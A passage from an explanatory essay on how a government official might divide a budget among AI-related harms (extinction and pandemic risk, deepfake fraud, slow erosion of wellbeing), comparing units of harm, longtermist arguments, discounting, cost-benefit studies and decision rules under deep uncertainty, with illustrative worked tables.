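Incident counts can mislead even more. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for harmful conversations about self-harm. The model counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries. One reported OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was a survey of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms, so neither was an incident in the ordinary sense. The counts imply that harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year, whereas Mengesha and colleagues estimated that it grew 1.7-fold.

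Such figures spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues recount that in early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post with the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The claim may well be true, since the charity's own clients are evidence of real fraud, but an informal post based on press reports could not establish the scale of that fraud.

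Before collecting any data, a researcher can guard against most of these errors by publishing the indicator, the baseline, the comparison and the smallest effect the study could detect. The official can ask the university to include all four in its application. If the university plans to choose its indicator after seeing which ones have moved, the official should not weigh its result against other estimates.

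## Comparing the three kinds of harm in common units

The official has a range of probabilities from the biosecurity agency, a number of victims and a sum of money from the charity, and no figure for the university. To rank the proposals, the official has to express all three harms in one unit. Several units are available, and each leaves out something people care about.

### Lives, years, wellbeing and money

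The simplest unit is the expected life saved. It counts a death at nine the same as a death at ninety, and it excludes nonfatal harms, including most fraud.

A *quality-adjusted life-year*, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, and a year of illness counts as less than one. Saving a child therefore counts for more than saving a ninety-year-old, but a healthy pensioner who loses her savings loses few QALYs, if any.

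A *wellbeing-year* is broader and can cover loneliness, unemployment or a fear of answering the phone. Here it means one year of one person's life at their usual level of wellbeing, so somebody whose wellbeing is a tenth lower for a year loses 0.1. But researchers have to rely on people's reports of their own lives, and people get used to their circumstances, so citizens who have slowly lost any say in how they are governed may report being as satisfied as ever.

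Governments often convert lives into money using the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that economists either ask people what they would pay or look at their behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Because the method depends on what people can afford, poorer countries that use it will put a lower value on their citizens' lives.

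None of these units directly measures rights or citizens' share of political control. A rigged election, for example, might leave everybody's health, income and mood unchanged. The legal scholars Posner and Sunstein, whom Shulman and Thornley cite, proposed also counting what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it similarly considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay so that wheelchair users could get in. An official could likewise ask citizens what they would pay to keep faked recordings out of elections. But the value of a right would then depend on how much everybody else cares about it, so the rights of an unpopular minority would be given a low value.

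### An illustrative comparison

Suppose the official has $10 billion and three ways to spend it. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, except for the world's population of about 8 billion.

One programme cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, for example from 1% to 0.99%. That saves 800,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, about a thousandth of the Department of Transportation's figure. If the programme cuts the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it saves 800 expected lives at $12.5 million each, slightly more than the Department's figure. The official could not tell from any later observation which reduction the programme had achieved.

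The second programme deals with a slow harm. Each year, a billion people each lose 0.1% of a year's wellbeing, or about nine hours' worth. The total loss is a million wellbeing-years per year. The programme halves the harm for ten years and so saves 5 million wellbeing-years.

The third programme prevents fraud. It protects 5 million people who would each have lost a fifth of a year's wellbeing, so it saves 1 million wellbeing-years.

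The table puts lives and wellbeing-years on one scale, on the assumption that each person saved from extinction would live another 40 years at their usual level of wellbeing.

| What $10 billion buys | Wellbeing-years saved | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk falls by 1 in 10,000 | 32 million | $313 |
| Slow harm halves for ten years | 5 million | $2,000 |
| Five million people escape fraud | 1 million | $10,000 |
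| Extinction risk falls by 1 in 10 million | 32,000 | $312,500 |

The extinction programme is either the best buy or by far the worst, depending on a number that nobody can measure.

### What reverses the ranking

The official only needs to know whether the extinction programme's risk reduction is above or below a threshold, not its exact size. The programme beats the slow-harm programme if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 64,000, and beats fraud prevention if the cut is more than 1 in 320,000.

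Those thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If the slow harm reduces people's wellbeing by 1% instead of 0.1%, halving it saves 50 million wellbeing-years and moves to the top of the table. If AI causes only a tenth of the measured loss, and the programme can affect only that tenth, the programme saves 500,000 wellbeing-years and falls below fraud prevention. The table also assumes that the slow harm stays constant, whereas the worry about slow harms is that they build up. If the loss began at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 points every year, the total over ten years would be 55 million wellbeing-years. Halving that would save 27.5 million, almost as many as the more effective version of the extinction programme.

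For the real biosecurity proposal, the event was a pandemic that kills at least a million people by 2030. No panel had estimated the chance of that exact event, so the official took a range of 0.08% to 21%, with a middle value of 1%, from estimates of related events. Suppose $10 billion removed a tenth of this risk.

| Chance of the pandemic | Cost per life if it would kill 1 million | Cost per life if it would kill 50 million |
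|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | $125 million | $2.5 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $200,000 |
| 21% | $476,000 | $9,500 |

The number of deaths matters as much as the probability. An official who spends months debating the chance of a pandemic but assumes it would kill a million people, because that was the minimum in the definition, could still underestimate the expected deaths by a factor of fifty.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

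The calculations so far include only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, and including them can change the result drastically.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that each of the ten trillion stars in our cluster of galaxies could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

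The argument holds only if future lives are worth living, each adds value however many others there are, and their distance in time does not count heavily against them. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. If those people cannot expect to live to see space settled, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. He judged that preventing it would then be "very important but not completely dominating", a concern on the scale of world poverty or disease.

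Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, applied the idea by comparing what money can buy. Their main claim is that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, which begins about a century from now. Their benchmark was malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimated the equivalent in lives for three kinds of spending on the far future, using three estimates of how many people are still to come.

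| Lives per $100 | If 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that limit pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The smallest estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth. The larger ones allow for settling space and for conscious digital minds. At the smallest estimate, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic prevention narrowly, but AI work still beats bednets by a factor of 4,000.

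The AI row has the most impressive numbers but the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and thought that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On those figures, $1 billion reduces the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, and $100 reduces it by at least 1 in a trillion. They acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, whereas the asteroid row starts from a survey of the sky with a known price.

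Longtermism does not automatically favour the biosecurity agency either. Greaves and MacAskill also count any lasting state of the world that is much worse than the alternative, even if nobody dies. One of their examples is an authoritarian ruler who uses superintelligence to crush all opposition and then hands power to an AI that shares his goals. If a gradual loss of public trust made such a regime more likely, the university could credit research that slowed the loss with the same enormous future benefits, but it would need evidence for that link, which it does not have.

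Counting future people makes the existential-risk programme, which came last in the illustrative comparison, far more cost-effective. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk by 1 in 10 million saves an expected 10 million lives, at $1,000 each. At 80 years per life, that is $12.50 per year of life, compared with $2,000 for the slow-harm programme.

### Why the future may be worth less than that

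Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count equally and that expected value is the right guide. In *High risk, low reward*, he disputes the arithmetic. People who stress existential risk usually think it is high. If the risk stays high, humanity probably will not last long, so saving it this century preserves far fewer than 10¹⁴ lives.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

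*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Suppose people cut this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life, because it secures this century and a chance at later ones. Multiplying the two gives a gain of *f* × *v*. The risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

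Reducing this century's risk is worth more if the value of each century grows. Suppose the second century were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth half a century of life at today's value if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 centuries if it is 0.2%. So people who expect the risk to stay high have less reason to claim that making this century safer has astronomical value.

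The main reply is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 20 centuries of human life, 200 times as much as in the simple model. The case for longtermism therefore depends partly on a forecast that future people will be far better than people today at managing dangerous technology. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported.

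In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad also questions estimates of the future population. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates reflect how many people a place could support, but birth rates have fallen well below replacement in most rich countries even though those countries could feed many more people. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the global rate settles at 1.66 births per woman. Thorstad acknowledges that such projections are uncertain over centuries, and they also leave out digital minds.

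The next table shows how these disputes affect the results for the weaker extinction programme, which spends $10 billion to cut the risk by 1 in 10 million. The third and fourth rows apply Thorstad's corrections for continuing risk to the 10¹⁴ estimate.

| People still to come | Assumption | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | Only people alive today matter | $12.5 million |
| 30 billion | Low birth rates continue | $2.6 million |
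| 40 billion | 10 billion people a century, 20% risk in each | $2.1 million |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion people a century, 1% risk in each | $99,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10 billion people a century for a million years | $1,000 |

Thorstad's corrections matter a great deal, but they do not settle the dispute, because nobody knows the future risk. If someone gives the time of perils hypothesis only a 1% chance and expects a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century afterwards, that possibility alone still adds about a thousand centuries to their estimate of humanity's expected future. The conclusion then depends on how much weight an official dividing a budget should give to small probabilities of enormous outcomes.

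### Discounting the future

Government analysts rarely add up future centuries at full value. They multiply each future cost or benefit by a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 50 years away counts about 23% as much as the same harm today. At 1% it counts about 61% as much, and at 7% about 3%. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%, while the office that reviews federal regulations has told agencies to use 3% and 7%.

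People commonly discount future benefits for three reasons, which apply to different things. The first, *pure time preference*, means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. Most people do this in their own lives, but it is harder to defend when the later benefit goes to someone else. At 3% a year, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting for moral goods.

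Another reason to discount future harms is economic growth. If people are richer in 50 years, an extra $100 will do them less good than it would do people today. This justifies discounting money, but not deaths or wellbeing-years, which already measure how well people's lives go. It can also mislead when the harm is a loss of income. In the scenario of gradual disempowerment, the economy grows while most people lose their wages. An analyst might discount their losses because the average person would be richer, but these people would be poorer, so each dollar would matter more to them.

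The last reason is that people may not survive to receive the benefit. A 20% risk of extinction per century justifies a rate of only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad's simple model in effect discounts for this reason alone. If the risk were as high as 10% every year for a decade, however, the chance of reaching the end would be 35%. Anyone who expects a short period of extreme danger therefore has a reason to give less weight to harms that arrive after it, including most slow harms. (The reason is weaker when the danger is an AI takeover, because people might survive one and still be lonely or poor.)

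Whether preventing the slow harm does more good than preventing fraud can depend on the discount rate. Suppose the slow-harm programme's 5 million wellbeing-years all arrive 50 years from now. They count as 3 million at a rate of 1%, 1.1 million at 3% and 170,000 at 7%. Preventing fraud saves 1 million now, which is slightly less than the slow-harm programme saves at 3% and far more than it saves at 7%.

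A constant discount rate also keeps the value of the future from being astronomically large. At 3%, an endless future at today's level of wellbeing counts for about as much as the next 33 years would without discounting, and at 1% for about as much as the next century. An official who applies 3% to everything therefore rejects strong longtermism in practice, perhaps without noticing that this is a moral choice.

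### The case that needs no future generations

Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave the longtermist argument out of this decision. They are sympathetic to longtermism but say the argument "overshoots". If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by living people for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley argue that voters do not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce the risk.

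They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing on Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. They then list measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, and project a total cost of under $400 billion over ten years. Their calculation is as follows:

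1. The measures reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

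The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and uses a high discount rate. Americans alive today would receive about four-fifths of the benefit. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, benefits are more than 20 times costs.

The first step is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point cut by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is an intuition rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme fails if the cut is smaller than about 0.06 points.

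Their case for preventing pandemics is firmer because it does not depend on an unprecedented disaster. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The biosecurity agency could base much of its proposal on this argument without estimating how likely someone is to design a virus with AI.

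The economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best division,

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. For a cautious first estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. The product of these three numbers, 1.8%, is the share of its income that society should spend on reducing the risk.

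The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Its results are much larger than the first estimate.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
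| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Modest concern for future generations | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied them, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones later told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

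The zeros matter to an official with a wide range of estimates. Jones notes that with a risk of 0.1% and the other baseline values unchanged, the model's optimal spending is zero. The low end of the official's range for the pandemic, 0.08%, is below that. The official took it from the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and extinction by then would be even less likely. But the zero arises partly because the model assumes that the first few million dollars are hardly more effective than the next few billion. If a few cheap safety tests provide most of the benefit, some spending makes sense even when the risk is low.

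The calculations also differ in scale. Over a decade, Shulman and Thornley's list includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while Jones's minimum would come to more than $3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley priced particular measures, whereas Jones asked how much safety would be worth buying if money could buy it. His model does not identify projects that could use so much money, and no evidence supports its assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. His result gives good reason to think that society spends too little on AI risk, but it does not reliably show how much to spend next year.

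Cost-benefit analysis of this kind compares a programme with leaving the money with taxpayers. Fraud prevention and the study of public trust might pass the same test, and the official would still have to choose between them. That choice depends on probabilities as well as values. Thorstad pointed out that doubts about whether AI would seek power affect the relative priority of immediate and distant AI harms, and also the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change.

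### Who is harmed, and who chose the risk

Total gains can exceed total losses even when a small group bears all the losses. Suppose software that detects benefit fraud saves 10 million taxpayers $10 each, and wrongly takes $40,000 from each of 2,000 families. The gain is $100 million and the loss is $80 million, so the software is a net benefit in dollars. In wellbeing-years it would probably be a net harm, since $10 makes almost no difference to a taxpayer and $40,000 can ruin a family. But measuring in wellbeing-years still makes a false accusation by the state no worse than a flood that does the same damage, and most people think a government owes the families something more.

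Philosophers object to such sums on several grounds, many of which Thorstad lists in *Three mistakes*. Some say rights limit what a government may do for a greater total. Others say duties to repair past wrongs come before duties to improve the far future. On either view, the state owes compensation to the Dutch families whom the tax authority wrongly accused, and the official should pay it before dividing what is left, without weighing it against a vaccine stockpile on cost per life-year.

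Others object to adding up small losses at all. A loss of a million wellbeing-years equals 25,000 deaths at 40 years each. Spread evenly over a billion people, it is the equivalent of about nine hours each, and none of them has a complaint close to that of a person who dies. Someone who refuses to add such losses will give the slow harm almost no weight. In practice, though, losses are seldom spread so evenly. When average wellbeing falls slightly, some people's lives usually become much worse, and an official who rejects the total should still count those people's losses.

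Consent also matters, because the value of a statistical life comes partly from workers who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. Nobody asked the pensioner whether she would accept a risk from AI or paid her to bear it. The companies that create the risk receive much of the profit. Jones told Gilson that they continue because each reasons that slowing down alone would change little, and that it may be more careful than its rivals. The same complaint applies to extinction, which would kill billions of people who had no say, so the justice objection does not always favour prioritising present harms over future ones.

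Who creates a risk affects who should pay to reduce it. Jones asked whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. If companies paid for reducing the risks they create, the biosecurity agency would need less of the official's budget, leaving more for the charity and the university. The cost per life is the same whoever pays, so the official should also record, beside each total, who would bear the harm, who chose to create the risk, and who profits from it.

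## Dividing a budget when the estimates cannot be trusted

The official has to divide the money before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is or whether AI is damaging public trust. Suppose the budget is $100 million, less than the three proposals would cost together. Under the ISO 31000 risk management standard, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, an organisation should rank its risks by likelihood and impact, then spread its effort in proportion to the expected harm. That rule does not account for how much money a problem already has or whether more would help.

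### Why the largest problem need not get the next dollar

Suppose one problem receives $1 billion a year and another, a tenth as serious, receives $10 million, and that 1% more spending on either solves 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million raises spending on the more serious problem by 0.1% and solves 0.01% of it. The same money raises spending on the less serious problem by 10% and solves 1% of it. That share is a hundred times larger, but the problem is a tenth as serious, so the marginal return is ten times higher on the less serious problem.

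This is the importance, tractability and neglectedness test, which Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives a later version with exact definitions:

- importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved;
- tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources;
- neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

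Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, so a problem can score well on two and still be a poor choice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and has few research institutes devoted to it. But many scientists think ageing is very hard to do anything about, which may be why so few institutes work on it.

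Neglectedness is the factor most likely to mislead. A problem's neglect is a reason to fund it only if returns diminish, with early money going to the easiest opportunities and later money achieving less. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) pointed out that if every unit of work achieves the same amount, the hundredth worker is as useful as the first. They suggested asking instead about *leverage*, which is how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole problem. Some projects even have increasing returns at first, such as a vaccine factory, which protects nobody until it can produce vaccines.

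If other funders share the official's values and judge well, they will already have moved money to where it does the most good, so funding a neglected problem will do no more good than funding a crowded one. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this argument and concludes that neglect is a weaker guide the more other funders' values resemble one's own. Funders may neglect slow harms because they overlook them, or because they looked and found nothing useful to fund.

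80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to score better than a broad one, such as global health, because somebody has already picked out the promising part of the broad one. "Cloned-voice calls to pensioners" will therefore look like a better investment than "the effects of AI on trust", even if some narrow project within the broader problem would do as much good.

### Following the expected value, however small the chance

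If the official had reliable estimates of marginal returns, the obvious rule would be to put each dollar where its expected value is highest. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson shows where this rule leads when the stakes are vast by imagining a donor with $2,000 and two charities. One will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day be used to run infinitely many happy minds. A donation to the second charity would almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is higher as long as the chance of success is above zero.

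*Fanaticism* is the view that, for any modest good that is certain and any probability of success, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make such a gamble better than the certain good. Most people find this absurd. It would mean letting the malaria victim die for a project that will almost certainly fail.

Refusing to bet on tiny chances of enormous gains is harder to justify than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹, and the ticket holder dies that night. To avoid this result, a person must at some point refuse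 an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

People who refuse the gamble often say that value has an upper limit, but this view also has an odd consequence. The value of an extra happy life would then depend on how close the world already is to the limit, so a decision about AI could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

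A 0.08% chance of catastrophe is small, but people insure their houses against less likely events. The charge of fanaticism is more serious when applied to the reduction in risk that the money buys, which may be 1 in 10 million, multiplied by trillions of future people. The official can avoid much of this dispute by checking whether the biosecurity programme still passes when only people now alive are counted. If it does, the case for it doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. If it passes only when future people are included, the official is taking the donor's gamble and should say so.

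### Precaution

An official who distrusts all the probabilities might prefer a rule that doesn't use them. One such rule is the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to human extinction by AI. Scientists disagree about whether that threat exists, and the paper argues that the principle is meant for such cases because waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

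The case for precaution is good where people predictably underreact. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave two reasons to guard against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Both reasons apply to AI, and the second supports precaution against slow harms equally well.

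But the principle is a poor guide to dividing money. The Rio wording covers only "cost-effective" measures, so applying it requires the comparison the official was trying to avoid. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that these forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. For example, banning an AI model might prevent a pandemic, but it might also delay a vaccine.

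The strictest version is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a problem where maximin may seem appropriate, since nobody knows the probabilities. It warns that the rule can cause problems when removing the worst case would be very costly, give up large benefits, or create new risks. Maximin also cannot decide how to divide this budget, because no way of spending $100 million rules out extinction, so every allocation has the same worst outcome.

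### Doing tolerably well in every future

Another approach is to find a plan that works acceptably whichever forecast turns out to be right. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises governments to think this way, arguing that policy cannot depend on one forecast of AI progress through 2030. One method for finding such a plan is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND think tank developed around 2000. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, where people can list the possible futures but cannot say how likely each is.

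*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of this approach. Two researchers wanted to know whether governments should fight climate change with carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, or both. They used a computer model to build 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions, and measured each policy by its *regret*, which is how much worse it did in a given future than the best policy for that future. Taxes and subsidies together could do better than taxes alone under some conditions, such as when people learned about a technology by adopting it.

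The same test works on the three invented $10 billion programmes compared earlier. The extinction programme might cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 or by only 1 in 10 million, and AI might cause all of the slow harm or only a tenth of it, so there are four possible futures. The figures are in wellbeing-years, and the last row assumes constant returns.

| $10 billion goes to | Least it saves | Most it saves | Largest regret |
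|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 32,000 | 32 million | 5 million |
| Slow harm | 500,000 | 5 million | 31.5 million |
| Fraud | 1 million | 1 million | 31 million |
| A third to each | 511,000 | 12.7 million | 20.8 million |

An official who wants the smallest regret should choose the extinction programme, because missing a chance to save 32 million wellbeing-years would be the worst mistake. An official who wants to save at least half a million wellbeing-years whatever happens should choose any of the other options. Both could call their choice robust. The three-way split meets that minimum and has much less regret than funding slow harm or fraud alone, which is a reasonable argument for dividing the budget.

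Mogensen and Thorstad call the second official's approach *robust satisficing* and raise two problems with it. The first is that counting the futures in which a plan succeeds seems to treat those futures as equally likely, which implicitly assigns them probabilities. Adding ten more futures in which the extinction programme fails would make it look worse, even if nobody had learned anything new. They think this objection may be answerable. The second problem is that it is unclear why anyone should settle for good enough. In response, they suggest treating each future as a voter who approves every plan that does acceptably well in it, so that one future with enormous stakes cannot outvote all the rest. This will not persuade people who think enormous stakes *should* outvote the rest.

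### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences, without using any probabilities. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it. One of the report's three leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term worries about AI belong together.

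| | Consequences fairly local | Consequences widespread |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond fast and contain the harm | Test before deployment, and keep ways to intervene afterwards |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for the long term and adjust early |

Cloned-voice fraud goes in the top left of the grid, an AI-designed pandemic in the top right, and gradual effects on jobs, education and independent judgement in the bottom right. The grid is useful because it gives slow harms their own place and matches each kind of harm to a kind of response. But it has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could place the same harm in different boxes, and it does not allocate money among the boxes.

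Monitoring suits slow harms that people can undo. The report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An AI tutor that could give them the answers improved their practice work, but when they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. A school that notices this can change the tutor next term.

Waiting for evidence is riskier when the damage is hard to reverse. In the toy model of damage and repair, the society that repaired 5% of its damage a year passed the collapse threshold in year 20, while the one that repaired 10% survived. If monitors can tell the two apart only once their damage differs by 10 units, they can't do so until year 14. The weaker society then has only five years to save itself by doubling its repair rate, so a law that takes seven years to pass and put into effect would come too late. Real monitors also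 wouldn't know where the threshold was. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments with climate games in which players stop contributing enough to avert disaster once they are unsure where it begins, even though all of them would prefer to cooperate.

The report's own definition of urgency includes the time left to intervene, so a slow harm that becomes visible only after that time has nearly run out is urgent now and belongs in the top right-hand box with the pandemic. The report also recommends early adjustment, such as help for workers changing jobs, and regular reviews of where each risk belongs. An official who follows it should therefore pay for some repair capacity from the start, and rely on monitoring alone only when the damage is reversible.

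### Splitting between moral outlooks

Even with perfect forecasts, the official would be unsure how to weigh a death against a wrongful accusation or a future life. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, faces the same problem. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains why the funder divides its money among four outlooks, each with a different priority: measurable gains in health and income, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific progress, and animal welfare.

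The page also gives the case against splitting the budget. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a failed grant does not bankrupt the people a charity hopes to help. On this argument, the charity should seek the highest expected impact and accept the risk of being wrong. Coefficient Giving replies that the outlooks disagree about what counts as good, and that there is no neutral scale for ranking them. It adds that the best opportunities within any outlook run out, and that a funder already working in several areas can change direction quickly. A government has a further reason to split its budget, because the taxpayers who fund it hold different outlooks.

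Suppose the official has equal confidence, or *credence*, in two outlooks. One gives catastrophe a weight of 0.90, present harm 0.05 and slow harm 0.05. The other gives them 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The average weights are 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175. The table shows how $100 million would be divided under different assumptions.

| Method, in millions of dollars | Catastrophe | Present harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
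| Average the weights, logarithmic returns | 55 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Average the weights, constant returns | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each outlook $50 million, constant returns | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but others already spend $100 million on catastrophe and $20 million on present harm | 21 | 40.5 | 38.5 |
| As in the first row, but the first outlook's stakes count ten times as much | 83.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

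With *logarithmic returns*, every doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. The next million is then worth the problem's weight divided by what it already receives. At the split in the first row, that comes to 0.55/55, 0.275/27.5 and 0.175/17.5, which all equal 0.01. Moving a million from any problem to another would lose more than it gained, so this is the best division. (It is also the case in which ISO's rule of proportional effort comes out right, provided the problems are equally tractable and nobody else is spending.)

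With constant returns, each million spent on a problem is worth that problem's full weight, however much the problem has already received. The hundredth million spent on catastrophe is worth 0.55, the same as the first and more than a million spent on either of the other problems, so the whole budget goes to catastrophe. The same would happen if its lead were only 0.34 to 0.33.

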